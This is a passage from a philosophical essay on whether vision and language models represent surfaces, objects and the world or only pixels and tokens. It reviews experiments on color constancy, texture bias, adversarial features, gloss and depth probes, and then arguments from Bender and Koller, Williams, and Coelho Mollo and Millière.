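The network scored 0.76 on a scale where 1 means a model agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. The best of the six other methods scored about 0.57, and the brightest-patch rule scored 0.02. The rule that takes the scene average to be gray sometimes did well by luck. The grass and trees gave the landscape a greenish average, so the rule's index was around 120 percent under green and yellow lights and below 15 percent under red and blue.

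The network's performance doesn't fully match people's. Adding objects to the scene reduced the network's performance far more than people's, although Heidari-Gorji and colleagues warn that the network's estimates for the five lizards were so close together in that condition that the index became unstable. Indoors, a rule based on color differences at edges had a smaller overall error than the network. The network also had extra training on the two scenes, an advantage the simple rules lacked.

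Even so, the table shows that a state need not be about a cue just because constancy disappears along with that cue. The common argument that it must be would also make human color vision about leaves' edges and scene averages. The bottom row shows why we should expect constancy to depend on cues. If someone repaints everything in a room to cancel the color of the lamp, the picture nearly matches one of the ordinary room in neutral light, so nothing that receives only the picture could judge the surface colors well.

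Heidari-Gorji and colleagues also stress that people are good at judging surfaces but poor at judging the light, and their network likewise estimates reflectance without first estimating the light. This is a problem for the intervention I described for black paper in the sun, which checks whether changing the reflectance estimate changes the illumination estimate to match. A system could represent surface color and still fail that check because it has no estimate of the light.

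On most theories that appeal to history, there is a good case that networks like these have distal content, because their training error depended on getting reflectance right and following the cues was a means to that end. But the surfaces in their training were simulated. The rendering software produced the pixels by multiplying a number in a scene file by another number. The network is much like Mendelovici's brain in a vat, whose experience of a yellow ball correlates with the state of a computer. A theory that assigns content by correlation or training history seems to imply that the network represents the number in the file. To say that it represents paint, one has to argue that the file and the paint share a property, perhaps because the software imitates how paint reflects light.

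### Networks that never saw a reflectance label

Most vision models in use learned from photographs, either captioned or unlabeled. In *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), Sun, Wang and colleagues ran 236 experiments on color, size and shape constancy with 155 models that answer questions about pictures. Performance varied widely. Some recent models do well on a related task, matching shiny and metallic materials. In *AppCon-Bench* (2026), Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia tested 12 models, and the best was right 79.9 percent of the time when the light changed, compared with 77.3 percent for people.

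A model's activations give more direct evidence of what it represents than its answers do. *CANDLE* (Jian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared networks' activations for scenes under strongly colored lamps and under plain light. The activations were more alike in DINOv3, a self-supervised network (trained on pictures without labels), than in CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, or in a network that learned from object labels. The comparison used only ten pairs of pictures.

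A network that ignored color completely would pass this test perfectly, which is a worse problem than the number of pictures. Self-supervised training often pushes networks toward ignoring color, because developers alter a picture's colors at random and train the network to respond as if nothing had changed. *Planckian Jitter* (2022) reports that this harms performance on tasks where color matters, and that replacing the random alterations with changes a real light could produce helps when a task depends on reflectance. Constancy requires a state that stays the same when the lamp changes and differs when someone repaints the mug, and Jian and colleagues tested only the first of these requirements.

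A system that uses DINOv3's activations to restore the colors of badly lit pictures beat earlier systems. But it also had access to the original pixels. DINOv3 might have contributed only the information that two patches belong to the same object, with the color coming from the pixels.

Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics*, showed 45 image networks faint striped patterns and compared the responses with human data. Many networks responded weakly to patterns that change slowly across the picture. Cai and colleagues suggest this may reflect some invariance to illumination, since light usually fades gradually across a wall while paint has sharp edges. The networks responded less regularly to colored stripes than to gray ones, and lacked a shift toward broader stripes that people show. DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, came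 closest to human vision overall. The experiment measured sensitivity to contrast, so it gives at most a hint about color constancy. A filter that discards slow changes would also remove gradually blended paint along with a shadow's soft edge.

### The Dress

In 2015, people online disagreed about the colors of a dress in a photograph. Some saw blue and black, and others saw white and gold. The same pixels fit a blue-black dress under one light and a white-gold dress under another, so the pixels alone don't determine the dress's reflectance.

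Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Discontinuous Prior-Mode Sections and the Geometry of Ambiguity in Intrinsic Image Decomposition*, used it to look for assumptions about light inside networks. Suppose that a system always settles on the most probable combination of surface and light. For most pictures, a slight change in the pixels changes the best combination only slightly. But where two combinations are equally probable, a tiny change makes the system jump from one to the other. A trained network changes smoothly, so it can only approximate the jump with a steep slope. Chen and colleagues model it as a function that stays close to the jumping answer while paying a penalty of strength λ for steepness. If the jump has size Δ, the slope at that point is about

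|Δ| / (2√λ)

For a jump of 1, the slope is 5 when λ is 0.01 and 50 when λ is 0.0001. CLIP doesn't output a reflectance, so the prediction was a sharp bend in the path its activations follow as the picture changes.

Researchers shifted the photograph known as The Dress in 75 steps from the warm color of light at 3,000 kelvin to the bluish color of light at 10,000. CLIP's activations changed direction most sharply at 6,473 kelvin, with a curvature of 73. For an AI-generated picture of an ordinary blue dress, the curvature peaked at only 35, at a different color temperature. DINOv2 also had a sharp peak for The Dress, and an older version of DINO had a weaker one. A masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in missing pixels, had the flattest response. This is consistent with the worry that such a network may not need to determine a surface's color.

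However, the peak is at 6,473 kelvin and the shift starts from standard daylight at 6,504, so the image at the peak is almost identical to the original photograph. That photograph was all over the web, where CLIP's training pictures came from, often with text about the two color combinations. CLIP may respond in an unusual way because the picture is familiar, not because it is ambiguous. DINOv2 learned without captions, which is evidence against an explanation based on the text, but the picture itself could still have been familiar, whereas the control dress was new to every network. A better comparison would use several ambiguous photographs that have never circulated.

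If the result holds up, it would show that some networks are especially sensitive at the point where one explanation of the surface replaces another, more so than we would expect if they responded only to the average color of the pixels. It would not show that the activations on either side of that point represent a blue dress and a white one.

### Albedo from image generators

Another approach is to extract reflectances from a network directly. Graphics researchers call the reflectance of a matte surface its albedo, and an albedo map shows a scene with the shadows and shading removed. *Generative Models* (2023) added small sets of trainable weights to image generators and trained these adapters to output albedo, shading and other scene properties. The method recovered such maps from almost every generator tested. The generators had learned to produce pictures, not albedo maps, so they may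 have contained this information because it helps make pictures realistic.

An adapter changes the network, though, so this is weaker evidence than a probe on unmodified activations would be. The researchers also used another albedo model's outputs both as training targets and to score the results, so they showed that generators can easily learn to imitate an albedo estimator.

More recent systems produce better maps with more supervision. Corbi and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator, on about 100,000 rendered indoor scenes with known albedo. They also penalized the network when its predicted albedo, multiplied by the scene's known shading, did not reproduce the original picture. The picture and the shading together determine the albedo, so this penalty is another way to train the network on the known answers from the rendered scenes.

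In *ReasonX*, Dirik, Wang and colleagues (2025) improved two albedo models using 10,000 real photographs without albedo labels. A separate model that takes both images and questions compared pairs of points in each photograph, and the albedo model earned a reward when its map agreed with the comparison. On a standard test against human judgments of which surface is darker, disagreement fell from 17.2 to 12.9 percent for one model and from 16.7 to 15.2 percent for the other. The comparison model had learned from rendered scenes with known albedo, so the training still depended indirectly on albedo labels. The test also counts agreement with people as correct, even where people misjudge which surface is darker.

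Chen and colleagues ran an albedo model on 1,998 rendered scenes and measured how much each pixel's albedo estimate changed when they made the picture warmer or cooler. The estimates that changed most also tended to be the least accurate, with a correlation of 0.41 after controlling for sensitivity to brightness and saturation. With the same kind of control, sensitivity to brightness and saturation had correlations with error of only 0.09 and 0.02. So even networks trained with albedo labels partly attribute the color of the light to the surface. This error, which people also make with The Dress, is possible for a state that represents surface color but not for one that represents pixel values.

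### What the camera has already done

All these arguments depend on changes in the light showing up in the pixels, but in an ordinary photograph, much of that change is missing. Before saving a picture, a camera usually estimates the color of the light and rescales the three channels so that white things come out white, which is called white balancing. In the evening light, a well-balanced camera would record the white paper as three equal numbers instead of 108, 90 and 54. Flachot and colleagues presume that cameras had already done this to the millions of pictures in ImageNet, a collection that developers have long used to train vision models.

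A network that only read off pixel colors would therefore seem to have considerable color constancy on ordinary photographs. Its training would also resemble that of the fixed-light copies, because pixel color and surface color would rarely differ. If a general-purpose model correctly names the color of a mug in a photograph, that is weak evidence that its internal states track the color of the glaze, because the camera may have already corrected for the lighting.

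White balancing doesn't remove all the variation, because it usually applies one correction to the whole picture. A lamp in one corner still turns its part of the wall yellow, and the shaded half of a white wall is still darker than the sunny half. Even the exact correction scored only 0.65 in the plain room with a single light. Photographs also contain sunsets and cameras' mistakes. Training on enough photographs therefore puts some pressure on a network to separate surface from light, but much less than the varied-light copies were under.

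Chen and colleagues warmed or cooled saved photographs, which imitates a badly balanced camera as much as a change of lamp. A network might handle such pictures well because it has learned about color casts in photographs. Before counting that as constancy about surfaces, we would want the network to cope with a real change of lamp too, including the shadows and reflections that move with it.

One could reply that human cones also adjust their sensitivity to the prevailing light before any signal reaches the brain, and nobody concludes that the brain represents adjusted cone signals. If we treat the camera as the network's eye, the combined system has color constancy, whichever part supplies it. That seems fair for a robot whose developers trained its camera and network together. It is harder to accept for a network given pictures from thousands of strangers' phones, whose makers tuned the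 white balance to please human viewers. Schulte's theory in particular requires the constancy mechanism to produce the state, and here part of that mechanism is in someone else's device.

The clearest test would be to train a network on sensor readings of real surfaces under many lights, without white balancing. In 2020, Flachot and colleagues found that such calibrated datasets rarely held more than a thousand images, so they rendered their own. Jian and colleagues used a dataset of about 4,500 images of real scenes under colored lamps.

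## Do vision models represent objects and scenes or patterns of pixels?

The clearest color results came from networks trained to predict true reflectances. Most vision models instead learn from object labels, captions or the pixels themselves, and this training doesn't obviously require them to track objects the way people do. Two experiments from 2018 and 2019 convinced many researchers that these models don't track objects that way.

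### A cat with an elephant's skin

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested people and image classifiers on pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another. In one, elephant skin fills the outline of a cat. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9 percent. People usually see a cat, even when the picture appears for only 0.3 seconds. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9 percent of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1 percent of ResNet-50's and between 17.2 and 42.9 percent for three other networks.

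The likely reason is that texture is often enough to get the labels right. A network limited to patches 9 pixels square included the correct label in its top five guesses for 70 percent of ordinary test pictures. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the training pictures in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. The small-patch network scored 10 percent on the repainted pictures, but a ResNet-50 trained on them chose the shape 81 percent of the time.

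Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the original test was unfair. The texture covered the background as well as the object, so there was more of it to find, and a "texture" made of clocks also contains small shapes. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them toward shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80 percent of its accuracy when a filter smoothed the texture away. It kept only 28 percent when they cut each picture into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which breaks up the shapes of parts. People kept 76 percent after the same shuffling, and a ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe kept 62 percent.

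By the researchers' own measures, however, the smoothing removed only about half of the texture, while the shuffling removed more than four fifths of the shape. So the experiment is good evidence that older networks need small shapes such as ears and wheels, but weaker evidence that they can do without texture.

Wrinkled skin belongs to an elephant as much as its trunk does, so a network with a strong texture bias could still represent elephant skin rather than pixels. Texture bias concerns which of the elephant's properties the network relies on, much like the disagreement over whether the toad's cells represent a worm or a small elongated object. Texture seems more proximal than shape partly because Geirhos and colleagues define it as a region of an image with the same statistics throughout. Elephant skin causes such regions in photographs, but a crumpled gray blanket might too.

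### Training on the wrong labels

Patterns that people can't see seem to be better evidence that vision models represent pixels. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to change a network's answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these pictures exploit real regularities in photographs, though many researchers had treated them as glitches.

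Let y be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and let a feature f be any rule that turns a picture x into a number, scaled so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. The feature is useful if

average of y · f(x) > 0

and it is also robust if the average stays above zero when an adversary makes the worst permitted change δ to every picture:

average of the lowest value of y · f(x + δ) > 0

Suppose that ear shape and some fine pattern in the pixels both have an average of 0.9. If the permitted changes can lower the value for ear shape by 0.1 and the value for the pattern by 2, the worst-case averages are 0.8 and −1.1. Only ear shape is robust, but ordinary training does not favor it over the pattern.

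To show that such invisible features exist, Ilyas and colleagues imperceptibly altered each photograph in a training set until a standard classifier assigned it to a randomly chosen category, then labeled it with that category. A photograph of a dog, for example, might be labeled "cat". They then trained a new network on the altered photographs. Most of the labels look wrong to a person, yet the new network correctly classified 63.3 percent of ordinary photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, where guessing would get 10 percent.

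In a harsher version, all the images in a category received the same wrong label, such as "cat" for every dog. A network that relied on features people can see would have learned to call real dogs cats. The new network still classified 43.7 percent of images correctly on CIFAR-10 and 64.4 percent on a simplified version of ImageNet, so the alterations must have contained patterns that go with cats in real photographs.

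This explanation doesn't cover every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes examples that use predictive features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit a weakness in one set of weights.

### Whiskers or the camera

Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a human phenomenon. They argue that networks use whatever features predict the label, and that people are surprised only because they can't see some of those features. That seems right, so we can't dismiss a feature as mere statistics just because we can't see it. Bees, for example, find nectar by ultraviolet markings that are part of the flower even though they are invisible to us.

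But a pattern that predicts "cat" in photographs could come from several places in the causal chain. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of these features respond to small parts of an animal, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose. Others might come from how people photograph cats, indoors and close up, or from how a website compressed its pictures.

The accuracy scores can't distinguish between these sources, because the test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, so any quirk of the collection would help with both. A more informative test would be to photograph new cats and dogs in the same rooms with a different camera, and check which invisible features still predict the animal. Features that still worked would be tracking something about cats, while those that failed would probably be regularities in a particular set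 of files.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes testing whether a network can learn good representations from these features alone, without being trained to predict labels, as it should if they were as useful as natural features. The paper concludes that they fail. But a whisker detector might also be useless for most tasks other than predicting labels, so failing this test would show that a feature is narrow, not that it is proximal.

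The altered dog photograph separates distal from proximal content, as does the worm-shaped pattern that an experimenter projects onto a toad's retina. But the network outputs "cat" whether it represents objects or patterns of pixels.

### Gloss without labels

In *Unsupervised learning predicts human perception and misperception of gloss*, Storrs, Anderson and Fleming (2021) trained a network on 10,000 rendered pictures of bumpy surfaces, either glossy or nearly matte, under six kinds of natural lighting. The network learned to predict each pixel from the ones before it and a ten-number summary of the whole picture. It received no information about gloss, lighting or bumps.

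Glossy and matte pictures were thoroughly mixed together in the raw pixels but separated in the ten numbers. A linear probe classified new pictures as glossy or matte with 99.3 percent accuracy, compared with 99.4 percent for a network trained on gloss labels. Lighting and bump height were also easier to recover from the pixel predictor than from the network trained on labels. Storrs and colleagues have a plausible explanation. A picture contains thousands of pixels, but a few facts about the surface, light and shape cause most of the variation in them, so encoding those facts helps a network summarize pictures briefly.

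They also moved the ten numbers in the direction that separates matte from glossy, and the network generated pictures that people ranked as glossier and glossier.

The pixel predictor also made mistakes similar to people's. People tend to think bumpier surfaces are glossier, even when the material is the same. For 50 new surfaces, the pixel predictor's gloss estimates accounted for 84 percent of the variation in people's ratings, compared with 73 percent for the true gloss and 40 percent for the estimates of the network trained with labels. These results suggest, but don't prove, that the pixel predictor had recovered gloss in the way that people do.

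*Human gloss perception reproduced by tiny neural networks* (Morimoto, Akbarinia and colleagues, 2026), a later study by an overlapping team, makes that harder to believe. The researchers collected gloss judgments from 295 people for 3,888 rendered pictures, which varied far more in shape and lighting than those in the earlier study. The averaged judgments had a correlation of only 0.52 with true gloss, although people agreed closely with one another. The researchers then trained a network with a single filter, 15 pixels square, to reproduce the judgments. The filter responds most strongly to a bright blob with diagonal streaks, and its strongest response anywhere in the picture is the gloss estimate. These estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with people's judgments, higher than those of any network trained on true gloss. The network that best recovered true gloss had a correlation of about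 0.9 with true gloss but less than 0.5 with people's judgments.

Sharing human errors is therefore poor evidence that a network has recovered a property of the surface, because a highlight detector would make many of the same errors. The evidence that the 2021 network separated gloss from lighting doesn't rely on shared errors, but it comes from a small world with two levels of gloss. Morimoto and colleagues' result is also awkward for representationalists, since it suggests that how glossy something looks may follow its highlights more closely than its reflectance. They could reply that highlights are still in the world, though highlights, like the tilted coin's ellipse, depend on the viewer's position.

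### Depth inside an image generator

In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) looked for representations of depth in Stable Diffusion, a model that generates a picture by removing random noise in steps. The version they used had learned from captioned pictures without depth information. They generated 1,000 pictures in 15 steps each, kept the 617 usable ones and fitted linear probes to the model's activations.

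One probe marked which pixels belonged to the main object. Its score was the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of pixels that two regions share, divided by the sum of their sizes. If two regions of 100 pixels each share 85, the score is 0.85, which was the probe's average by the last step. The best score for a network with random weights was 0.30. Another probe estimated depth with an average error of 0.47, compared with 0.95 at best for the random network. Both probes did nearly as well by the fifth step, when the unfinished picture would have looked mostly like noise to a person.

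Chen and colleagues then changed the activations in the first five steps to shift the probe's outline of the main object. With the same prompt and starting noise, the object in the finished picture moved as well. Its median Dice score against the intended outline was 0.69, compared with a baseline of 0.46. Changing the depth activations also changed the picture's apparent depth as intended, so the generator was using both the outline and depth states.

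It isn't obvious, however, that a state like this can be inaccurate. A generator's activations cause the picture, whereas a scene causes the activations in a network fed by a camera. The generator's activations are more like a builder's plan than a surveyor's report, and a plan isn't mistaken just because the room doesn't exist yet. But during training, the network received existing pictures with noise added and had to estimate the noise. In the photographs among them, the apparent depth usually came from a real place. On a theory that appeals to history, those cases can count toward what the state represents, provided that tracking depth helped the network estimate the noise.

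### Several views of one room

A network could learn what depth usually looks like without being able to relate one view of a room to the next. In *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) used video to test whether networks can relate views in this way. They kept each network's weights fixed and trained a probe on its activations for four frames of a clip. The probe had to predict the position of every visible point in a single three-dimensional space and how the camera had moved. The table gives the average error in the points' positions, in arbitrary units.

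| Network | What it learned from | Single objects | Large scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Separate pictures, no labels | 0.559 | 2.814 |
| V-JEPA | Video, no labels | 0.439 | 1.576 |
| WAN2.1-14B | Video, in order to generate it | 0.284 | 1.051 |
| Fast3R | Pictures with known 3D layouts | 0.262 | 1.379 |

WAN2.1-14B was not trained on three-dimensional data, yet its error on large scenes was about a quarter lower than that of Fast3R, a network trained for this task. Fast3R did slightly better on single objects, but those clips came from a collection it had trained on. DINOv2, which processes each frame separately, was about as good as V-JEPA at estimating depth within a frame of the object clips, but much worse at fitting the frames together.

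The probe was itself a small network, so it computed part of the answer. The same kind of probe performed much worse with DINOv2, which suggests that the probe couldn't compute the whole answer on its own. The correct answers came from another network, VGGT, which had access to every frame. Huang and colleagues didn't test whether changing the activations would change a generated video to match.

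### Pictures of nothing

A vision model might also represent something between the pixels and the scene, namely what the picture seems to show. A photograph of a dollhouse held close to the lens may look like one of a real house farther away. A state that represents a large, distant house is then right about what the photograph seems to show but wrong about what was in front of the camera.

Generated pictures don't come from an actual scene. Chen and colleagues had no real room to measure when Stable Diffusion generated a picture of a hotel room, so they had to use another program to estimate depth from the finished picture. Their probe could only have matched the depth that the picture showed. The gloss network's surfaces were also virtual, but a scene file specified them, as with the rooms in the color experiments.

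A network trained on separate pictures gains little from distinguishing a real scene from a picture of one, but a network trained on video gains more. If a camera slides 10 centimeters to the side, a chair 1 meter away shifts by about 5.7 degrees in the view, and a tree 10 meters away by about 0.6 degrees. On a poster 2 meters away, a printed chair and a printed tree both shift by about 2.9 degrees, so a network that treats the poster as a window will predict the next frame wrongly. This may partly explain why networks trained on video did better at fitting views together, although plenty of the video on the web is animation, which doesn't record a real scene.

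How much this matters for experience depends on whether the network represents a house or a picture of a house. If its state represents a large house over there, it attributes distal properties to something, and representationalists already allow that nothing may have those properties, as in hallucination. Only a theory that explains representation by causal contact has to explain where those properties came from. A state that represents *a picture of a house* attributes a property to the picture, and seeing a house does not consist in representing a picture as having that property.

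### Blue strawberries and five-legged dogs

Models that answer questions about pictures usually combine an image network with a language model. When such a model answers that a strawberry is red, the answer may come from the picture or from a learned association between strawberries and red. Researchers can tell which by altering the picture.

In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) showed three models pictures of everyday objects in altered colors, such as a blue strawberry. When asked questions like "What color is this strawberry?", the models were right 82 to 84 percent of the time, almost as often as with objects in their normal colors. When asked questions like "What color are most strawberries?", they often gave the color in the picture, and their accuracy fell from at least 84 percent with normal pictures to between 38 and 47 percent.

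Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, traced the remembered color in five models to only 2.5 to 4.8 percent of their attention heads, which move information between positions in the input. Switching those heads off changed 68 to 96 percent of correct answers about the usual color to the color in the picture. It changed at most 7.5 percent of correct answers about the strawberry in view. Color answers therefore seem to come from the picture unless these heads override it.

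The answer "blue" suggests that the models don't only repeat what text says about strawberries. But it isn't evidence that they report surface color rather than pixel color. The experimenters recolored the strawberry by changing the hue of its pixels, so a model that read the pixels and ignored the lighting would also answer "blue".

Counting tests give the opposite result. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) showed five of the leading models of the time pictures of animals with an extra leg, such as a five-legged dog. The models counted the legs correctly in 2.12 percent of cases. They averaged 17.05 percent across seven kinds of altered picture, including logos with an extra stripe, but scored 100 percent on unaltered pictures of familiar subjects. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with 16 newer models and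 554 pairs of pictures. The models averaged 91.6 percent on the normal pictures and 49.5 percent on the altered ones, on which people scored 97.5 percent. In 77 percent of their errors, the models gave the usual count.

Relying on the usual count can be sensible. Suppose one dog in a million has five legs, and a model miscounts a normal dog's legs as five 1 percent of the time. When the model counts five, the chance that the dog really has five legs is only about 1 in 10,000, so a system that represented dogs and knew a lot about them ought to distrust that count. But this can't fully explain the models' errors, because average accuracy rose by only 4.3 points when Alzahrani and colleagues told the models that some of the pictures were altered and that they should count only what they saw.

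The models already contained some of the missing information. In two models the researchers examined, attention to the relevant parts of the picture was higher when the model counted correctly, by 35.2 percent in one and 19.6 percent in the other. Artificially strengthening that attention raised accuracy by an average of 3.3 points across 14 models. The gain is small, so it supports only a modest claim that the models fail to use information they have.

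The source of the usual count is less clear. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, and Alzahrani and colleagues infer that the knowledge must come from the visual side. But a model could recognize the parrot in the picture and then recall a fact it learned from text. Vo and colleagues favor text as the source, and found that adding the subject's name to the altered picture lowered accuracy by another 2 to 6 points. An answer of "four legs" for an ordinary photograph of a dog is therefore weak evidence that any state of the model represents that dog's legs.

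### What objects add to color

Flachot and colleagues' color networks learned to separate surface from light because their training penalized errors about the surface. The gloss network learned a similar separation without that penalty, though only in a simple virtual world. The video generators, trained only on video, contained information about the layout of real places. Stable Diffusion also passed an intervention test of a kind that most of the color experiments did not include.

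DINOv2, one of the networks from the color experiments, may connect the two kinds of evidence. In *DINOLight*, Oh, Kwon and Cho (2026) compared its activations for the same scenes under different lighting. The early layers changed with the lighting, while the deeper layers were more stable and distinguished objects from one another. The comparison relied on visualizations, not a numerical test, and a network could get the same stability by discarding color. Still, the result is consistent with a process that discounts the lighting in forming a representation of the object.

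The disjunction objection applies to objects as it did to color, but the list of inputs is more unwieldy for a room than for a patch of paint. The list has to include every view from every position and how each view changes as the camera moves, whereas a single layout of the room accounts for all of them. Someone who defends externalism only for spatial properties should also care more about these results than about those on gloss.

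Theories of content still disagree about the networks that learned without labels. On Schulte's theory, there is a good case that a network represents a room if it tracked that room through many views and lighting conditions during training. Neander's and Millikan's theories give less support to the view that Stable Diffusion, the video generators and the gloss network represent scenes, because these networks, like those that fill in missing patches, tracked scenes as a means of getting pictures right. On all three theories, there would be a stronger case that a robot represents objects if it learned from the same video and then had to pick up mugs, because it would fail whenever it misjudged a mug's location, however well it predicted the pixels.

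## Do language models represent tokens, the world or what people say about it?

A text-only model learns only from what people have written and, unlike a robot, never handles a mug. Philosophers have proposed three things its states could represent: patterns among tokens, the things the writers wrote about, and what people say and believe about those things.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes a case that helps to separate these answers. Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, and for a while hardly anyone hears about it. A language model that finished training before the move still completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw". The internal state behind that answer is inaccurate if it is about Poland, but accurate if it is about which word usually comes next, since people still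 write "Warsaw", or about what most people believe. We can separate text from belief by supposing instead that everyone hears of the move but censors keep it out of print.

| Case | State about text | State about Poland | State about people's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few people hear of the move | Accurate | Inaccurate | Accurate |
| Everyone hears, but nobody can print it | Accurate | Inaccurate | Inaccurate |

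In ordinary cases, a language model's answers fit equally well with its representing tokens, the world, or what people say about the world. Choosing between these requires a theory of content, and most people in this debate use theories that philosophers developed to explain what frogs and toads represent. They disagree mainly about what a language model's training selects for.

### The octopus on the telegraph line

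The best-known argument that language models represent tokens is a story Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published in 2020. Two English speakers on separate desert islands send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A super-intelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and starts replying to one of the islanders as the other would have. Its replies about coconuts are sensible, although it has no way of connecting the signal "coconut" with coconuts. Bender and Koller conclude that the octopus doesn't know what the messages mean, and that a model trained only on text doesn't either.

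As Williams points out, this argument is about understanding, and a state could be about coconuts in a system that understood nothing. But the story seems to apply to content too. If only signals reach the octopus, it is hard to see how its states could be about anything else.

Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus would be stuck if an islander asked how to build a coconut catapult. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells the story without this prediction, because language models now give plausible answers to such questions. In this version, the islanders may never notice the switch. The argument then depends on the premise that a system can represent only what reaches it. That premise would also imply that human vision can represent only the light that reaches the retina.

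A better reason to doubt that the octopus represents coconuts is that people write about coconuts that are absent, eaten, imaginary or wished for, whereas signals from the eyes usually depend on what is in front of them. Williams considers this a significant obstacle to explaining by correlation alone how a system trained on words could represent the things they describe.

### The company that words keep

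Mallory makes a more exact case for the token answer by applying teleosemantics to word embeddings, the rows of learned numbers that stand for words in a language model. Umeå University's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* outlines a plan that naturally starts with Word2Vec, an algorithm that Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013.

In one version of Word2Vec, the program goes through a text and pairs each word with a real neighbor and with k words that it draws at random. It gives every word a row of numbers v, and another row u for when the word appears as a neighbor. Training adjusts the rows so that the product v · u is high for real pairs and low for random ones. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2014 that, if the rows are long enough, the best possible result is

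v · u = ln [Pr(word and neighbor) / (Pr(word) × Pr(neighbor))] − ln k

Suppose "mug" is the word in 1 pair out of 10,000 and "coffee" is the neighbor in 1 out of 1,000. By chance, they would occur together in 1 pair out of 10 million. If they occur together 50 times as often as that, and the program draws 5 random words for each real neighbor, the product is ln 50 − ln 5, or about 2.3. The probabilities in the formula are all frequencies in text.

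On a teleosemantic theory, the content of these rows depends on what training selected them for, which was matching words to contexts. Mallory concludes that their descriptive content consists of facts about the contexts in which words appear. The row for "mug" is therefore about the words that occur around it, not about mugs themselves.

Someone who thinks language models represent the world can accept this conclusion about Word2Vec. The algorithm learns a table of values and has no later layers to work out what situation a sentence describes. A large language model has dozens of layers between the incoming tokens and the prediction, and training might keep a state in the middle layers for some other reason.

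### Two conditions for reference

Coelho Mollo and Millière start from a problem that Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. If you tried to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese, every definition would lead you to more words and never to the things they refer to. A model's activations seem to have the same problem, since they lead only to more activations and finally to tokens.

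Researchers use "grounding" for several different ways out of the dictionary. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five, and argue that four of them link a representation only to other representations: to sensory images, to other words, to a conversation partner's interpretation, or to entries in a database. What they want is reference, the link between a representation and the thing it is about. The final version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), gives two conditions for it:

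1. the state stands in the right causal relations to the thing, so that it carries information about it; and
2. a history of selection has given the state the function of carrying that information.

The first condition is fairly easy to meet. People who wrote about mugs had usually seen some, and what they saw affected what they wrote. Even word order often follows the order of events, as in "The mug fell and broke". The causal chain from mugs to the model is indirect, but so are the chains that connect many human thoughts to their objects. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it.

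The second condition is harder to meet because training compares a model's output with text. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that predicting the next token is only the model's proximate function. By predicting tokens, the model may also acquire an ultimate function, such as describing things correctly. They look for that function in both stages of training.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that language models meet key conditions of each of four kinds of theory of content: informational, causal, structural and teleosemantic. They are more tentative about whether the models have beliefs and desires. The models' behavior in games suggests the kind of planning that beliefs and desires would require, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't consider the evidence decisive.

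Several theories imply that the models have representations, which is reassuring but helps less with determining what those representations are about. A theory can count a state as a representation and still have trouble ruling out nearer links in the causal chain as its content. For example, a state that carries information about the city of Warsaw carries even better information about the word "Warsaw".

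### What predicting text rewards

Coelho Mollo and Millière cautiously argue that predicting text is sometimes enough for reference. Their argument relies on there being many more descriptions than situations. Suppose people ask for the capitals of 200 countries in 50 different phrasings. A model could memorize all 10,000 questions and their answers, or it could learn 200 capitals and 50 phrasings. Learning those 250 items takes much less capacity, so training should favor states that track whatever underlies the different texts. Their clearest example is a network trained on records of moves in the board game Othello, whose activations track the pieces on the board. They claim this only for limited domains, because most text doesn't follow fixed rules as games do.

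However, the reduction is the same whether the 200 items are facts about countries or pairs of words. The 50 questions about Poland may be linked by the fact that Warsaw is its capital, or only by the pairing of "Warsaw" with "Poland" in certain kinds of sentences.

Williams develops this objection for theories on which a representation has the same structure as what it represents. Two structures match if we can pair off their parts so that relations among the parts of one correspond to relations among the parts of the other. In a rat's hippocampus, for instance, cells that respond to neighboring places are strongly connected, so the pattern of connections matches the layout of the places. But such matches are easy to find. Distances among the possible states of a frog's brain could match distances among the asteroids of a distant galaxy by luck, and the frog would not be representing asteroids.

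For Williams, a match therefore counts only if the system exploits it. Later processing must be sensitive to the internal structure, and the system's success must depend on how well that structure matches the thing in question. A match between the frog's internal structure and asteroids would not count, because the frog's success does not depend on asteroids.

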